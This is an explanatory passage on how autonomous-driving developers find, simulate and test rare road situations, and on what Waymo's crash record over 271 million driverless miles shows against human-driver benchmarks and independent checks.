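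The evidence that data volume alone helps with rare scenes is weaker. In the NVIDIA study, even lane changes, a routine maneuver that made up 3% of the data, improved more slowly than lane keeping.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving models on up to about 80,000 short scenes from Waymo's public data and tested them in closed loop. Models that imitated human drivers stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the models got better at disregarding distant cars that didn't matter, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous car too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken prediction inside the model, its plan shifted towards a safer path,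 so the late prediction seems to be part of the cause. These were research models trained on scenes without traffic lights, and a commercial system may do better. Still, the result shows that a model's average score can improve while its ability to handle emergencies lags behind.

### Building a dataset of rare scenes

To test models on rare driving situations, researchers build datasets made up almost entirely of them. They first have to decide what counts as rare, and have done so in quite different ways.

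Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving to build WOD-E2E, a dataset of 4,021 clips in 11 categories. It used rules to find events such as cyclists losing control, uniformed people directing traffic, and pedestrians doing something unsafe because the car is autonomous. For one category, it used Google's Gemini model to find unusual objects. Because a rare scene may have several acceptable responses, human raters scored three possible paths for the critical moment from 0 to 10, and a model gets credit for staying close to a good one. Training a baseline model on the dataset raised its score on similar scenes only from 7.14 to 7.22, so collecting rare clips doesn't guarantee that a model will learn much from them.

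To show that their clips were rarer than those in other datasets, Xu and colleagues had Gemini rate each scene's rarity from 0 to 100. This is a little circular, since Gemini also helped choose some of the clips.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to logs from the driverless-car company Motional. An unusual object counts only if it changes what the car does, such as by making it brake or change lanes. A person with a disco ball would not qualify on the pavement but probably would in the road. Gemini scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts confirmed 82% of the clips that scored 5 or more. The resulting dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, with explanations of what the car should do and why.

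Datasets of real crashes are small. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) presents the TUM Traffic Accident dataset, which contains ten crash sequences recorded by roadside cameras and lidar on a motorway near Munich. The team also ran an automatic detector on 128 days of recordings. It identified about 832,000 vehicles and found 3,748 standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns.

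These choices rest on a confusion between rare, difficult and dangerous situations. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out that a rare situation may be easy to predict and a common one very dangerous. They separately measure how badly a model predicts a road user's path, how soon a collision would occur, and how complicated the movement is. Prediction error depends on the model, so a scene in the tail for one system may be routine for another.

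None of these methods compares a scene with a particular system's training data, which Koopman's definition of an edge case requires. Gemini would probably rate a damp road as ordinary, even if the system's training data contained no damp roads.

### Learning from takeovers

Ren and colleagues started with 11,162 takeover recordings. They had to deal with drivers often reacting late, because a model that simply copies the recordings learns to wait until the last moment.

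Their method first creates alternative paths by moving the driver's correction between half a second and 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the original software's candidate paths. A second model, trained on good driving and on the moments before takeovers, scores all the alternatives. If one scores clearly higher than the path the car took in the six seconds before the takeover, it replaces that path as the training example. The rest of the recording is unchanged.

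The researchers tested the result in simulated reconstructions of 587 difficult scenes from other takeovers. The original software succeeded in 70.9% of them, a version that copied the recordings in 75.3%, and the new version in 81.6%. The largest gain was in left turns across oncoming traffic, where successes rose from 20 to 34 out of 47. When the car had to pass an obstacle with traffic coming the other way, successes rose only from 20 to 25 out of 49. The version that copied the recordings was slightly worse than the original software at this and at handling cars that cut in.

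This is a substantial improvement from a modest amount of data. However, the simulated traffic followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show how other drivers would respond to the car's new behaviour. The training and test scenes also both came from takeovers, so the gain applies to the kinds of trouble that drivers notice.

### What triggers miss

Every trigger depends on some sign that a moment is worth saving. A takeover trigger works only if the driver notices the problem, and a hard-braking trigger works only if someone brakes. If a car passes within inches of a cyclist whom neither the driver nor the software has detected, nothing flags the recording. A learned system's most worrying errors are of this kind, because a network that mistakes a person in a yellow raincoat for a sign with high confidence doesn't produce the uncertainty signal that could trigger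 a recording.

Rare situations are harder to find when a car has no human driver. The developer loses takeovers, the most direct trigger for collecting data, just as mistakes become more serious. Requests for remote assistance can partly replace takeovers, but the car makes them only when it detects that something is wrong.

Selection rules can also miss rare situations. The rule-based part of the Munich crash detector can find only rear-end collisions, and the detector's neural network checks for crashes only after that part raises an alarm. nuReasoning's test could exclude a strange object from the dataset if the car should have braked for it but didn't, because the car's behaviour never changed. Mobileye says that Meteor looks for recurring failures and does not pursue "black swan" events, which are combinations so unusual that they are unlikely to happen twice.

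Developers can also have people review randomly chosen driving, which requires no trigger. At the rate Waymo found, a reviewer would have to watch about 3,100 miles of driving, or roughly 124 hours at 25 miles per hour, to see one mile of the long tail, and would also have to recognise it.

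## How far can simulation and scenario libraries fill the gaps?

A developer can create a rare situation in a simulator instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. Simulated crashes injure no one, thousands of computers can run tests at once, and engineers can repeat one dangerous moment with small changes until they understand it. Waymo (2026) reported billions of miles of simulated driving when its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a driver. The usefulness of those simulated miles depends on where the simulated traffic comes from and whether it responds to the car.

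### Replayed, reactive and generated traffic

In log replay, the simulator plays back a recorded drive with new software driving the car in place of the original. This is a good way to check whether the new version would have braked for the sofa in the earlier example. But as in Ren and colleagues' takeover tests, the other road users don't react to the car. If the new version brakes a second earlier, the van behind may drive into it, although a real van driver would have slowed down.

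The camera images also have to change when the car takes a different path. Developers often rebuild the recorded scene as a 3D model and render it from new angles. According to Waymo, these reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because no camera recorded those views.

In reactive simulation, every road user has a model that chooses its next move from the current positions of the others, so a van brakes when the car in front of it does. The model may be a set of rules or a neural network trained on human driving. The results are reliable only to the extent that these models behave like real drivers, including in the rare moments when people drive badly.

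In a generated world, a neural network produces the sensor data frame by frame, in response to what the car does. An engineer can ask for a scene that nobody has recorded.

### How developers build a scenario library

A scenario library is a catalogue of described traffic situations, each of which a developer can vary and run as a test. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation that ended in 2019, popularised a scheme that makes each situation more precise in three steps:

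1. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car".
2. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges. The automated car might travel at 80 to 130 km/h and the other car at 60 to 130 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds.
3. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, for example 110 km/h, 85 km/h, 18 metres and 3 seconds.

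A simulator can run the concrete scenario. With these values, the gap would close in about 2.6 seconds, before the other car finished changing lanes, so the automated car would have to brake or steer away.

ISO 34502 (*Road vehicles*, 2022) sets out a full testing process based on such scenarios. The developer first states what the tests should show and defines the relevant range of scenarios, then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. The standard deals separately with risks from traffic (for example, a car cutting in), perception (low sun) and vehicle control (an icy bend). The developer then chooses concrete scenarios, divides them between simulation, test track and public road, runs them, and judges whether any unreasonable risk remains.

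ISO also describes a second analysis that starts from the driving system instead of the traffic. This is sensible because a list of traffic situations could easily miss a weakness specific to one system, such as trouble detecting people in yellow clothing.

The standard covers only limited-access highways, so it leaves out most of the places where driverless taxis operate. ISO 34505, a newer standard in the same series, adds criteria for rating scenarios by how frequent, critical and complex they are.

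### How quickly the parameters multiply

The cut-in above has four parameters. With ten values for each, a developer can test every combination in 10,000 runs. Six more parameters, such as rain, road grip, the angle of the sun and how hard the other car brakes afterwards, raise the total to 10 billion. If a run takes one second, 10,000 computers can finish them all in about 12 days. A second vehicle with four parameters of its own raises the total to 100 trillion, which would take the same computers more than 300 years.

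Even this is a simplification, because real drivers keep making choices. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated motorway traffic in which eight cars near the tested car each chose among 33 actions every tenth of a second. Together, the eight cars have 33^8, or about 1.4 trillion, possible combinations of actions at each step.

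Developers therefore test only some combinations of parameter values. A common method is to choose runs so that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together at least once. For ten parameters with ten values each, this takes a few hundred runs at most, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

A developer that ran all 10 billion versions of the cut-in could truthfully report 100% coverage of that scenario, but only of the versions the library defines. A car that cuts in while a mattress slides off its roof is missing from the library unless somebody made loose cargo a parameter. A library of a thousand fully tested scenarios might contain 99% of the situations a car meets on the road or 99.99%, and the developer can't tell which from the number of completed tests.

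In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) discuss how to verify perception networks and write that the number of possible configurations "casts serious doubt on any claims of coverage".

They also point out that a test needs a definition of correct behaviour. In their example, a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether this was right depends on who else was in danger, and any simple rule about red lights will be wrong in some cases. A scenario library can therefore be missing pass criteria as well as situations.

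### The curse of rarity

A developer who wants to know how dangerous a car is, and not just which tests it passes, can randomly sample simulated situations in proportion to how often they occur on the road. The share of runs that end in a crash estimates the real risk. But almost every run is uneventful, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. It affects training as well as testing.

Liu and Feng put the problem in mathematical form. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only a share ρ of the examples contains useful information about danger, and that the contributions of all the others average out to zero. The ordinary examples still add noise. If the individual contributions are about as large in ordinary examples as in dangerous ones, then

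variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with the ordinary contributions set to zero.

When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the network would need a million times as many examples to compensate. A batch of 1,000 examples has a 99.9% chance of containing no dangerous event, so nearly every adjustment to the network would be pure noise with respect to danger.

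Liu and Feng consider the assumption of equal contributions most plausible early in training, so the formula is better for explaining why it is hard for a system to start learning about danger than for predicting how a mature system will improve. Standard methods for unbalanced data don't help much, because they usually handle fewer than 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one.

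Discarding the ordinary examples requires somebody to decide which ones are ordinary. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng warn that keeping only crashes would not work, because the network must also train on near misses to learn from successful escapes. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

### Getting more from each simulated run

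The cost of random testing is easy to calculate. If an event has probability p in each run and the tester wants a relative error of ε, the number of runs needed is roughly

N ≈ 1/(p × ε²).

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with an error of 10% takes 100 million simulation runs, because those runs would produce about 100 events, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10.

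Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by making the dangerous event more common in the test and then correcting for the change. Suppose a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard while a motorcycle is alongside, so that the car can't swerve. Each condition occurs independently in one run in 1,000, so both occur together in one run in a million. If the tester changes the simulator so that each condition occurs in one run in 10, both occur together in one run in 100, and 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes.

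Taken at face value, this crash rate is 10,000 times too high. The tester corrects it by giving each crash a weight, which is its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

w = (1/1,000 ÷ 1/10) × (1/1,000 ÷ 1/10) = 1/10,000.

The 100 crashes then count as 0.01 of a crash in 10,000 runs, or one crash per million runs. The estimate and its 10% error are the same as before, but they require only 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

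Suppose a mattress falling off a lorry also causes a crash in one run in a million, so the true risk is two in a million. If the simulator contains no mattresses, the estimate stays at one in a million, and further runs make it more precise without bringing it closer to the true risk.

An error that is harder to notice occurs when the simulator includes mattresses but the tester lets them appear only as often as they do on real roads. In 99% of cases, 10,000 runs will include no mattress crash, and the tester will report half the true risk with an apparent error of only 10%. In the other 1%, a single mattress crash counts at roughly full weight and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, fifty times the true figure. The method is right on average, but any one set of 10,000 runs will almost certainly give an estimate that is much too low.

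Feng and colleagues state a formal requirement that the sampler must have some chance of producing every situation that could lead to a crash. A tester can check this only against a model of the road, because checking it against the real road would require a complete list of what can happen there.

### From a twentyfold to a two-thousandfold speed-up

O'Kelly and colleagues were among the first to apply importance sampling to a complete driving system, from camera images to steering commands. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, whose driving was modelled on recordings of highway drivers. They ran a batch of tests, selected those with the shortest time to collision, shifted the sampler towards the conditions that produced them, and repeated. The resulting sampler surrounded the tested car with other cars and made those behind it drive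 20% faster.

The sampler produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. This gain is far below the 10,000-fold gain in the invented example, where the tester already knew which two conditions caused the crash. The real search involved about 500 variables, and the researchers kept the sampler close to normal traffic so that the simulated drivers would stay human-like and the weights stable. In one comparison, 100,000 runs with the sampler and 100,000 random runs both gave an estimate of about 20 dangerous events per million, but the standard error was 9 with the sampler and 14 with random runs.

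O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated risk is most useful when the model of normal traffic is accurate, but add that the sampler can find dangerous situations even when the model is wrong. Finding them is still useful because engineers can fix a failure without knowing how often it would happen.

Feng and colleagues dealt with the large number of variables by interfering with the simulated traffic as little as possible. Nearly all the cars drive naturally nearly all the time, and a neural network controls when one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. To train such networks, they removed the moments that were irrelevant to a crash and joined up the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, while a network trained on the full data made no progress.

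On a 400-metre section of two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused a crash in roughly one test in 310, compared with one in 6 million for natural traffic. The weighted results agreed with the natural ones for each type of crash. For a full 25-kilometre trip, the number of tests fell from 1.7 million to 1,800.

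The researchers then put a real car with open-source driving software on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each.

These savings are impressive, but they apply to a narrow part of the long tail. Feng and colleagues refer to a model that sorts scenario features into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Their study concentrates on moving objects and road geometry. They call their estimates "unbiased" in the sense that they match the study's own simulation of natural traffic. If the drivers in that simulation never reverse along a slip road, the accelerated version can match it perfectly and still omit that danger.

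Later work has tried to improve how well systems recognise dangerous moments in advance, on which all this depends. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) first filters out the clearly safe moments and then trains a model to classify the harder ones. The method works even when safe moments outnumber dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to one, but so far they have tested it only on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker, which are much simpler than a street. Other researchers have worked on traffic whose aggressiveness a tester can adjust, as in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025).

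### Generated driving worlds

Generated worlds could widen the range of hazards a simulator can produce, whereas importance sampling only changes how often it produces the ones it already has. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data for Waymo's own sensors.

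Engineers can control the simulation through the car's actions, the layout of the road and its traffic, or a written description. They can check whether a car that gave way in a real encounter could safely have gone first. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Most simulation models in the industry are trained only on driving data, while Genie 3 was trained on a much broader range of data. Waymo can therefore use it to generate scenes its fleet has never observed, such as an elephant, a tornado, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The announcement consists mainly of such examples and gives no figures for how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road, or for how much the scenes have improved its driving.

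*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a more modest use of generated data. It starts from real videos of rare events, filmed by a single front camera. Driving models usually need several views, so a generator works out how the filming car moved and adds the missing side and rear views to the real footage.

The researchers used these videos to train Alpamayo R1, a driving model developed at NVIDIA. They tested it in closed loop, with a simulator that redraws the camera images at every step from wherever the model has driven:

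| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random drives and rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% |

The second row shows that ordinary driving data accounts for about 85% of the gain in score and most of the fall in collisions between the first row and the third, which is the improvement Liu and colleagues emphasise. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adapting the model to this kind of data rather than from learning about rare events. The comparison between the last two rows is more encouraging, because it suggests that generated views are nearly as useful as real ones.

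The test was also small, with 53 simulated events and two runs of each. The collision rates look like fractions of only 17 or 18 scenes. If so, the fall from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two collisions.

Adding more generated data did not always help. When the researchers included rare events from Waymo's public dataset, scores rose for unusual vehicles, cyclists and work zones but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections. The average score did not change, and the collision rate went back up to 5.6%. Many of the intersections in the original data had cones or closures that overrode the lane markings, or police officers or workers directing traffic. The Waymo data contained few cases with cones or closures and none with people directing traffic. Scores at intersections also fell when the researchers added Waymo's real camera views, so the generator probably did not cause the drop.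 The content of the added videos seems to have mattered more than their number.

### Does simulated driving match the road?

All these results come from simulators or test tracks, so their value depends on how well simulated behaviour carries over to the road. Simulated drivers are one source of error. Suppose real drivers swerve into an occupied lane once in a million opportunities, and simulated drivers do it twice. This error is tiny by most measures of accuracy, but it doubles the estimated risk from swerving. Such errors can make the car look safer or more dangerous than it is, and Liu and Feng note that they can limit the value of simulation for both testing and training.

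The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reports that long generated simulations tend to drift away from reality and that the models hallucinate. For instance, a generated cyclist might pass behind a parked van and never reappear, and a car trained on many such scenes could learn to ignore people it can no longer see. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving in closed loop.

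A generated scene can look convincing even when its camera views are inconsistent with each other. *OpenLongTail* used software to find matching points between the generated views and checked whether the matches were geometrically possible. About 82% of its matches were possible, compared with 19% for the best rival method. This is a large improvement, but almost a fifth of the matches were still inconsistent with the cameras' positions.

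Developers can measure the gap by performing the same manoeuvre in simulation and on a test track, and ISO 34502 includes guidance on qualifying virtual test platforms. This comparison works well for braking distances and ordinary lane changes. It is hardest for the rare crashes that developers most need to simulate, because it requires data from real crashes. Checking a simulator's predicted crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, by the same calculation as for deaths. If a certain kind of crash happens once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 960 million miles to produce that many, roughly three and a half times Waymo's driverless total.

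### Can a simulator produce anything new?

One objection to relying on simulation is that a simulator can vary only what its makers put into it or what its training data contains. If both omit a hazard, more computing will not produce it. The usual reply is that new situations are mostly new combinations of familiar parts, and a simulator can generate these combinations far faster than a fleet can encounter them.

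Some good evidence supports this reply. The trained traffic in Feng and colleagues' experiments caused crashes that nobody had scripted. In one, three cars closed in on the tested car from different sides. In another, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, which let a second car change lanes into it 2.8 seconds later. Both crashes consisted entirely of ordinary manoeuvres. Waymo's snow-covered street of palm trees is similar, since the model can combine what it learned separately about palm trees and snow. Simulation is therefore strong at producing new combinations, which is the gap that extra driving fills most slowly.

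Even when a simulator can produce a combination, a person or a search program still has to choose it from an enormous number of others. People readily think of elephants and tornadoes. They are less likely to request a damp road, or a worker whose hand rests on a loose stop sign, because neither seems remarkable until a car gets it wrong. Automated search helps when it has a signal to follow, such as a shrinking time to collision. It has much less to guide it when the car's mistake is to misread a sign. ISO 34502 suggests constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios, but this too is limited to what the simulator can vary.

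The parts of a simulated scene must also behave correctly together. A video model may generate realistic images of flood water but get its depth or the way it reflects a laser pulse wrong. If few of Waymo's recordings show deep water, the generated lidar data for a flooded street is partly a guess, and a car that passes the test may have learned to handle the simulated water rather than real water. In the stop-sign example, the simulator can easily draw the person and the pole, but somebody still has to specify whether the car should go or wait.

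Simulation is therefore much more useful for finding failures than for measuring risk. A single realistic failure is useful even if nobody knows how common it is. Estimating the overall crash rate, however, requires knowing how often each combination of conditions occurs on real roads. Generating a scene with an elephant in it doesn't show how often a car will meet one.

Simulation is most valuable after a car has met a new hazard on the road. Once one car has encountered a mattress, engineers can test thousands of simulated encounters at different speeds, in different lanes and in different weather, and add them to the regression tests for later software versions. In the first encounter, the car has to rely on whatever it learned from other objects.

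## What does the crash record show after 271 million driverless miles?

Simulation can find failures, but only driving on real roads shows how often a car crashes. Waymo's latest figures, from September 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles up to the end of June. "Rider-only" is the company's term for driving with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of fault:

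| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
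| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the car behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review identifies only one in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might share the blame. In that crash, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica. The review relies on Waymo's own crash descriptions, though Waymo would find it hard to misreport which car hit which.

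Raw crash counts are misleading for a growing fleet. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

The human benchmark starts with state police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties Waymo serves. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, then has to account for several differences between the two sets of records.

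Human crash statistics often count crashes, while a fleet's record counts its own cars that crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. For comparison, Waymo therefore counts the human-driven vehicles involved in crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in those crashes per million miles.

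People also fail to report many crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably slightly understate its cars' advantage.

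The last adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre, for an average of 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is 5.2, the rate human drivers would average on the fleet's mix of streets. Waymo does this calculation with much smaller areas and repeats it as its driving patterns change. Between the March and June figures, the human benchmark for injuries in San Francisco fell from 7.25 to 6.71 per million miles. The headline percentage can therefore change partly because the benchmark did.

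Waymo can't adjust the human benchmark for the time of day, because the data on human mileage gives only annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark crash rate is too low for a fair comparison.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes. If crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This treats the 58 as exact, so the true range is somewhat wider, but chance alone can't explain a gap of this size.

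The trend is also good. Through the end of March, over 220.6 million miles, Waymo reported a 94% reduction in serious crashes, or 47 fewer than expected, which again implies that three occurred. About eight more would have been expected over the next 51 million miles, but apparently none occurred.

However, the most recent count could still rise. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the crash "unknown" until it obtains that report. It requests the report only when its own filing to NHTSA called the injury serious or fatal. A crash that Waymo filed as "moderate" and the police recorded as incapacitating would therefore be missing, while the same crash between two human drivers would count. If two such crashes were missing, the reduction would be 91%.

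### The insurance institute's check

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. To account for under-reporting, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed the driverless-car crashes that people wouldn't have reported, instead of adding the crashes that people don't report.

Three researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or nothing that counts as a crash had occurred. All three read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

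Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then. They had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The judgments were subjective, but every "maybe" was counted against Waymo. Counting only the 25 definite cases would have given a reduction of 88%.

The 81% figure closely matches Waymo's own 82%, which is reassuring, but the results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76%. Their reduction for all police-reportable crashes there is only 35%. One likely reason is that they compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places Waymo didn't serve at the time, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight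 to the busy streets where its taxis mostly drive. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the institute's figures for injury crashes are more favourable to Waymo than the company's own.

Waymo's latest injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, including minor injuries, while the institute's uncorrected human rate is 1.49. Even in this deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's cars have fewer than half as many injury crashes per mile. Waymo's adjustments affect the size of the difference but not its direction.

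Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3% (4% in the institute's press release). The difference means very little because Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate. By June 2026, with 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The institute also found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on three crashes.

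Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside. A crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure, which explains part of the drop in injury crashes. Empty cars can't explain most of the drop, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for crashes that set off an airbag.

### What insurance claims add

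Crash rates include every crash, whoever caused it. Insurance claims are a better indicator of fault, because a liability insurer generally pays only when its own customer is responsible. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over about 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. By Waymo's account, its cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

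The study also compared the driverless cars with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which have better safety equipment and fewer claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90%. This is evidence that the driverless cars' advantage doesn't come only from being newer than the average car.

The reduction in property claims is larger than the 68% reduction the institute found in police-reportable crashes, as one would expect if other drivers cause most of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have. But according to NBC Bay Area, Waymo wrote the report with its partners at Swiss Re, so it is not an independent check.

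### Why the record can't settle the question of deaths

At RAND's average death rate for US drivers, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths, and even a much safer fleet could easily have one or two.

News and federal reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo before the end of June 2026, and another after it:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a car hit a Waymo from behind at high speed while it was stopped at a red light, according to a summary on SegmentFault. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five. NBC Bay Area calls it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An earlier death in Tempe, in 2018, involved a self-driving test car with a safety driver.
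- In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian before turning into a parking lot. Less than a second later, another car hit the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing (2025) gives the company's account). The federal filing, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, puts the Waymo's speed at 8 mph.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

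The first two should be among Waymo's three serious crashes under its rules, because in each, another vehicle touched the Waymo and somebody died in the same sequence of collisions. The Waymo did not drive into anyone in either crash.

Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison than RAND's average, which includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. On surface streets in four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about six times per 271 million miles. Two involvements instead of six would be a reduction of about two-thirds, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to about 20% more. The data is therefore consistent with driverless cars being much safer than human drivers in this respect, or no safer.

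Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since both usually come from violent collisions. But the ratio of injuries to deaths among human drivers may not hold for driverless cars.

### Is the comparison fair?

The most obvious worry is that Waymo produces most of these figures itself. It chooses the outcomes, the benchmark and the adjustments, and it has changed some of them. In 2025 it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website, and then stopped comparing crashes that cause any property damage. Waymo (2025) explained that California's police records miss many minor crashes and that new federal rules had made counts of minor damage impossible to compare. These reasons are sound, but the changes also removed a less flattering kind of result from the website.

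Waymo publishes its mileage, its benchmark data and the federal identification number of every crash, so outsiders can redo the analysis. The law requires companies to report crashes, and hiding a serious one would be risky. Two of the insurance institute's researchers had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist of good practice for such studies. The institute's work is still a real check on the method, but it is a weaker check on the underlying data because the institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and most of the crash descriptions.

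Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than this doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Sober drivers would be a higher standard, but they would need to have less than a fifth of the average injury-crash rate for Waymo's 82% reduction to disappear, which seems implausible. It is less clear how Waymo would compare with drivers who are sober and always watching the road, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, and their crash rate can't be calculated without that figure. The average driver is still the right comparison for deciding whether a taxi ride has become less dangerous, because the cars replace average drivers.

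Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison is still fair because the human figures come from the same areas, but the result can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. All 271.3 million miles come from five metropolitan areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), which get little or no snow. The data exclude newer cities such as Dallas, where the cars have the least local experience.

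Freeways are another gap in the record, because Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them for a separate comparison. The 95% figure doesn't cover freeway crashes, which tend to happen at higher speed. In the urban areas that the insurance institute studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways.

The record also pools many versions of the software, so a good average could hide a recent version that is worse. Waymo responds that most of the driving is recent and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are correct, so a serious new fault could go undetected in these statistics for months.

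### One company's record

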